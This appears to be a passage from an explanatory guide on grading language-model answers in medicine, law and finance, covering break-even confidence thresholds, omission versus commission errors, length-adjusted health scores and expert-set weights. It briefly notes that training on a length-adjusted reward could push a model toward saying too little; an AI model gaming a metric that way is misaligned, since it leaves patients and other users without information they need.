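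The six models that Jafari and colleagues tested were better at including a few highly important facts than at covering everything relevant. When only the single most important fact counted, models often scored lower if relevance alone, rather than the combined rating, determined which fact that was. This suggests that they tend to state the most prominent fact about a subject first. Over the full set of facts, their scores with relevance alone were about the same as with the combined rating, and sometimes slightly higher.

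With all facts weighted equally, no model covered more than 11% of the reference facts for biographies. Jafari and colleagues conclude that incompleteness is a bigger weakness than unsupported claims, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision.

The importance formula is also an equal-weight sum, so it has the drawback described earlier. A fact rated lowest for relevance and highest for salience still gets half the maximum weight, whereas a product would give it none. The formula may also count much the same judgement twice, because the prompt defines salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query", which is close to its definition of relevance.

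## How should graders weigh detail against error when mistakes are costly?

Importance weights reflect how much an answer loses by leaving a fact out, but not how much harm it could do by getting the fact wrong. In medicine, law and finance the two can be very different, because a wrong figure can hurt someone who would have been fine with no figure.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a correct detail is worth *b* to the reader, a wrong one costs *c*, and leaving the detail out is worth 0. If the detail has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value is

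*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*:

| Cost of a wrong detail | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Same as the benefit of a correct one | 50% |
| 3 times the benefit | 75% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

Ordinary accuracy scores belong in the first row because they don't penalize errors, so a guess can only help. Huang and colleagues' values for a fine claim, 1 if supported and −1 if not, belong in the second. Under their values, a model with a 70% chance of being right about "1 June" should give the day, but it should not if the penalty for a wrong date is nine times the reward for a correct one.

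Relevance affects the rule through *b*, the benefit. A detail that doesn't help answer the question has no benefit, so its threshold is 100% and including it isn't worth any risk of error. Specificity affects all three quantities. A more specific claim is usually worth more and less likely to be right, and it may also do more harm when wrong, because people act on an exact figure more readily than on a rough one.

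### Stating the threshold in the test

According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), models keep guessing partly because most tests reward guessing. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring if it names a day, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. OpenAI recommends penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit when a model expresses uncertainty appropriately.

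The research paper behind that post proposes stating a confidence threshold in a test's instructions. By the break-even rule, a threshold of *t* corresponds to a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each point a correct answer earns. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0.

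OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two models show how much the penalty matters. The last three columns score those results per 100 questions, each with a different penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 0 | If they cost 1 | If they cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −651 |

The older model, o4-mini, outscores gpt-5-thinking-mini only when the penalty for an error is less than about 4% of the credit for a correct answer. At a penalty of 9, both models score far below 0, which is what a program would score by always replying "I don't know".

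That last comparison is a little unfair, because neither model was told about the 9-point penalty for an error. The best argument for stating the threshold is that a model can't adjust its caution sensibly without being given the penalty.

A threshold also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reports being 90% sure. If *c* is nine times *b*, each of those details has an expected value of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, which cancels the gain from one correct detail. Small errors in confidence matter most at high thresholds, since a model that is right 98% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as one that is right 99% of the time. Graders should therefore measure how often a model is right at each level of confidence before relying on the threshold.

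### When leaving the detail out also does harm

The rule so far assumes that leaving a detail out costs nothing. Suppose a nurse at a remote clinic asks how much adrenaline to inject for a severe allergic reaction. On an invented scale, the right dose is worth 1 and a wrong dose costs 9, so the model would need to be 90% sure. But the patient may get worse while the nurse looks for the dose elsewhere. If that delay does harm *m*, the model should give the dose when

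*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*m*

which means

*p* > (*c* − *m*) ÷ (*b* + *c*)

| Harm from leaving the dose out (*m*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 9 or more | 0% |

A threshold of 50% looks reckless for a drug dose, but it follows from assuming that the nurse has no better source. If the answer can direct the nurse to the dose printed on the clinic's emergency kit, the harm from leaving the number out might be only 0.5, and the threshold returns to 85%. Graders should therefore compare an answer that gives the dose with the best answer that doesn't, rather than with no answer at all.

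Measuring both values against leaving the detail out is often simpler. If omitting the dose causes a harm of 4, the right dose leaves the patient 1 + 4 = 5 better off than no dose, and a wrong dose leaves the patient 9 − 4 = 5 worse off. The original rule then gives 5 ÷ (5 + 5) = 50%, the same as before. This method needs only two numbers and avoids counting the harm of omission twice.

The harm from a wrong dose is also an average. If nine wrong doses in ten are slightly off and do 2 units of harm each, and the tenth is a tenfold overdose that does 72, the average is 9. A model that often misplaces a decimal point would do more harm per wrong dose and need a higher threshold, even if it gave no more wrong doses in total.

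### Omissions and wrong advice in medicine

In medical answers, omissions may be the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. It used 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, each with ten variants that altered details without changing the right advice.

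The rubrics list 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug at a certain dose. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. More extreme ratings mean more serious errors:

| Potential harm | Rating if the action is needed | Rating if the action is harmful | Weight |
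|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing was worse than any model, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A grader that looked only for false statements would give an empty answer a perfect score.

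The 80% figure warrants caution because the model grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. The figure is therefore best read as the potential for harm if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan.

*IatroBench* (2026), another medical test, scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky behaviour, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Claude Opus averaged 0.0, so the difficulty of the question alone doesn't explain GPT-5.2's omissions.

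Detail can also make bad advice look careful. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a woman with melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead and specified three drugs to give first, an infusion time of 90 to 120 minutes, and checks of vital signs every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. The researchers present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. It is specific and relevant, but its details explain how to give an infusion that shouldn't go ahead.

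#### What the severity weights mean

Wu and colleagues use their weights in an F1 score that combines the share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate with the share of needed actions that the answer includes. With the same weights, the break-even rule gives very different thresholds for different actions. If leaving out a needed action is a severe error and recommending it unnecessarily is a mild one, the model should recommend it when the chance that the patient needs it is above 1 ÷ (24 + 1) = 4%. If the severities are reversed, the threshold is 24 ÷ (1 + 24) = 96%. A single confidence threshold for all medical advice would be badly wrong for one of these actions.

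The researchers chose the weights by searching for values around which the ranking of models stayed stable, not by making a clinical judgement that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. That is useful for a leaderboard, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. A hospital deciding how much risk to accept would need weights based on consequences.

The experts' agreement is also weaker than it seems. The experts counted as agreeing if all three ratings fell within two points of one another, as they did for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet this definition, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. In 84% of cases, either all three ratings were identical or one was a single point away from the other two. Even a single point can matter a lot, because an error counts as severe only if all three experts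 rate it so. If one expert changes a rating from 9 to 8, the error's weight falls from 24 to 8.

An answer that names the right drug but a different dose or duration gets half credit. This is reasonable if the answer gives seven days of treatment instead of five, but a tenfold overdose could get the same half credit unless the rubric also lists that dose as a harmful action.

#### Whether the reader uses the detail

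A correct detail benefits a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with help but often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice.

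The study didn't test whether long answers made recommendations easier to overlook. If they do, adding a minor detail could reduce the benefit of an important one, and the break-even rule would need to subtract that loss even when the minor detail is true.

### Adjusting health scores for length

A grader worried about omissions may end up rewarding sheer length. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has this problem because a longer answer has more chances to meet the positive criteria in its rubrics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, therefore reports scores adjusted for length:

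Adjusted score = original score − *k* × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

On a scale from 0 to 100, *k* is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI says it makes this adjustment because needlessly long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and because developers could otherwise raise scores by making answers longer without making them better or safer.

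OpenAI estimated *k* by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, so *k* is roughly the number of points a model gains by writing 500 more characters. For HealthBench Consensus, a version where length hardly affects the score, *k* is 0.20.

The table combines HealthBench results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

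| Model | Average characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 977 | 47.1 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest original score and the lowest adjusted one. Its answers were 2,222 characters over the limit, which lowered its score by 2,222 ÷ 500 × 2.99 = 13.3 points. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now considers more informative for its strongest models, GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score was 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 60.5. Astra's answers were slightly shorter, so its lead doesn't come from writing more.

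#### What a length penalty misses

HealthBench's length adjustment depends only on the number of characters, not their content. It deducts 0.6 points for a 100-character warning to stop taking a drug, the same as for 100 characters of padding. Including the warning raises the score only if the rubric awards enough points for it to outweigh the deduction.

The length adjustment also doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Two answers of the same length lose the same number of points, even if one recommends a dangerous dose. The rubric can include penalties for unsafe content, but a rubric written in advance may not cover an error nobody expected.

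The formula also gives every 500 characters the same value, which fails for very short answers. GPT-6 Sol's answers were 787 characters shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its original score was 8.5 points lower. It lost about 5.4 points per 500 characters, nearly twice what the formula allows for. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI similarly explains that GPT-6 Sol's answers are shorter than those used to calibrate the penalty and cover fewer of the details in the rubrics. The first thousand characters of a medical answer seem to contain more of what matters than the third thousand.

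The formula would raise an empty answer's score from 0 to about 12 points (2,000 ÷ 500 × 2.99). No developer would release a model that says nothing, but training with the adjusted score as the reward could push a model toward saying less. OpenAI doesn't tell models about the penalty during the test, so they can't tailor their answers to it there, but this wouldn't prevent the problem in training.

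When Wu and colleagues added a length penalty to NOHARM's measure of coverage, the ranking of models barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99. However, the prompt asked for about 200 words, so there may have been few long answers to penalise. The result doesn't show that length would be harmless in a test that didn't suggest a length.

### Required points in legal answers

A grader can check an answer against a list of what it should contain instead of penalising length. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) did this for legal questions in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, using a method called DeCE. A language model first turns a gold answer, which is a trusted reference answer to the question, into a list of criteria. A model grader then gives one score for whether the content of the answer being graded is accurate and relevant, and another for how many of the required points it covers.

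The same grader runs the two checks separately, and a final step combines them, according to *Thomson* (2026), a later paper from DeCE's developers. The developers compared the scores with the judgements of four legal experts, each with at least ten years of practice or academic work. DeCE's correlation with the experts was 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a model grader that gave a single overall mark and 0.12 for traditional measures of textual similarity. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in the experts' judgements that each method can account for, about 61% for DeCE and 12% for the single mark.

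The gold answer may explain part of this gain, because it specifies what the grader should look for. The method also works only for questions that have a gold answer.

DeCE combines accuracy and relevance in one score. An answer with a false deadline could therefore lose as many marks as an answer with a true but irrelevant piece of legal history, although these are very different faults for a lawyer.

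Counting required points also doesn't show which ones are dangerous. Suppose someone asks how long they have to appeal a civil judgment in a US federal court. A gold answer might contain three points:

- The limit is usually 30 days.
- It is 60 days if the federal government is a party.
- The time runs from the entry of the judgment.

An answer that leaves out the 60-day limit for appeals in suits against the government covers two of the three points, as does one that leaves out the usual limit. With the first answer, someone suing the government would just file earlier than necessary. But with the second, a reader in a private dispute might take 60 days as the general rule and lose the right to appeal.

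Yu and colleagues found that general-purpose models did better on coverage, while specialised models did better on accuracy and relevance. Which is better depends on who uses the answer. Coverage may matter more to a lawyer who checks every statement, because they can remove errors but may not notice a missing point. Someone without a lawyer is less able to spot a false statement, so accuracy may matter more to them.

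Breaking the scores down by jurisdiction and question type revealed weaknesses that all the tested models shared and that a single average would have hidden. *Thomson* lists among these weaknesses requests for particular sources and questions that need several steps of legal reasoning.

Experts needed to revise 11.95% of the criteria that the model wrote. Using the model therefore saves a lot of work, but experts still need to review its criteria. If an answer has eight criteria and each independently has a 12% chance of needing revision, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

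### Counting errors on high-stakes prompts

DeCE needs a gold answer, but a grader can look for factual errors without one. OpenAI does this with difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which it chose because correct answers are especially important to the people asking. A model grader with web access checks the answers. OpenAI reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one.

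The choice between the two measures depends on how people use the answers. The share of claims that are wrong suits readers who check each statement and discard the bad ones. When people act on the whole answer, a single error may be enough to do harm, so the share of responses containing any error is more suitable. That measure also favours models that say less.

In August 2026, OpenAI compared two updated models with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT:

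| Model | Reduction in factual error rates, high-stakes prompts | Reduction, two other sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | more than 60% | about 30% |

Of the other two sets, one represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and one contains conversations in which users had flagged errors. Luna improved about twice as much on the high-stakes prompts as on these two sets. General factuality results would therefore have underestimated its progress on medical, legal and financial questions, and for another model they might overestimate it.

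A relative reduction doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to use, because a 60% reduction could lower the error rate from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 20%. OpenAI also chose prompts that tend to produce errors, so even the absolute rates on this set don't show how often people encounter errors in ordinary use.

Neither measure accounts for how serious an error is. If one answer about a mortgage gives the wrong year for the bank's founding and another gives the wrong fee for early repayment, each contains one error, but only the second could cost the borrower money. Both measures also ignore omissions, so an answer that leaves out the fee has no error to count.

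For its newer models, OpenAI has published results on a different set of prompts, drawn from conversations that users flagged. Its September card reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from early October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from later that month, also cover only flagged cases. These results don't show whether the improvement on medical, legal and financial prompts has continued.

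One advantage of the flagged conversations is that OpenAI also measures how often a model repeats the particular error a user reported. Users cared enough to report these errors, so the measure gives a rough indication of which errors matter to people. It misses errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most dangerous.

### A procedure for setting the weights

None of these methods provides weights that would suit every question. SCORE's formula has this problem too, since it gives the type of hazard 60% of the weight whatever the question is. A team can set weights for its own questions in four steps:

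1. List the details on which the reader's decision depends.
2. Mark which details are dangerous if wrong and which are dangerous if missing.
3. Have domain experts estimate how much each detail helps if it is right and harms if it is wrong, compared with the best answer that leaves it out.
4. Grade the answers, and report the severity of errors separately from the overall score.

The table applies the first three steps to the question about how a Miami water utility should prepare for hurricanes. The values are invented, and engineers would need to set them for a real list.

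| Detail | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the generators under full load | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Number of days of chlorine to store | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Date on which the season opens | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Date on which Hurricane Andrew struck | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The generator test has a low threshold because an unnecessary test wastes some fuel, while a generator that fails in a storm can leave a city without water. The opening date has a high threshold because the utility can easily look it up, and a wrong date that is three months too late leaves the utility's equipment untested.

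Graders should base the list of critical details on what the decision requires, not only on models' answers. Wu and colleagues built their list of medical actions from the suggestions of eight language models, and physicians then reviewed it. If all eight models missed a needed action and the reviewers didn't notice, no answer would lose marks for leaving it out. Asking an expert to write down the critical details before seeing any answers would reduce this risk.

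Experts may find it hard to judge whether one outcome is nine times as bad as another. They could instead say how sure a model should be before it gives a detail, and the break-even rule converts their answer into a ratio. At a threshold of 95%, an error counts 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as much as a correct detail. Each expert should answer separately, so that the team can see how much they disagree. If varying the weights within the experts' range changes the order of the models, the test doesn't support a firm ranking.

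Models can do much of the grading once experts have set the values. In NOHARM, physicians rated the actions and a model grader matched each answer to them. The grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80 by weighted kappa, compared with 0.78 between physicians. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a group of models to judge medical harm on seven dimensions. This is easier to scale, but the models also decide how bad an error is, so a team would first need to check their judgements against those of experts.

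Graders should report severity separately because a weighted total can hide it. If a mild error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of 24, a model that makes 24 mild errors gets the same total as one that makes a single severe error. A hospital might accept the first model and reject the second. Graders should also separate severe errors of omission from severe errors of commission, since asking for more complete answers may reduce omissions but add wrong advice.

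A small test may miss severe errors if they are rare. If 100 independent answers contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 answers with no severe errors.
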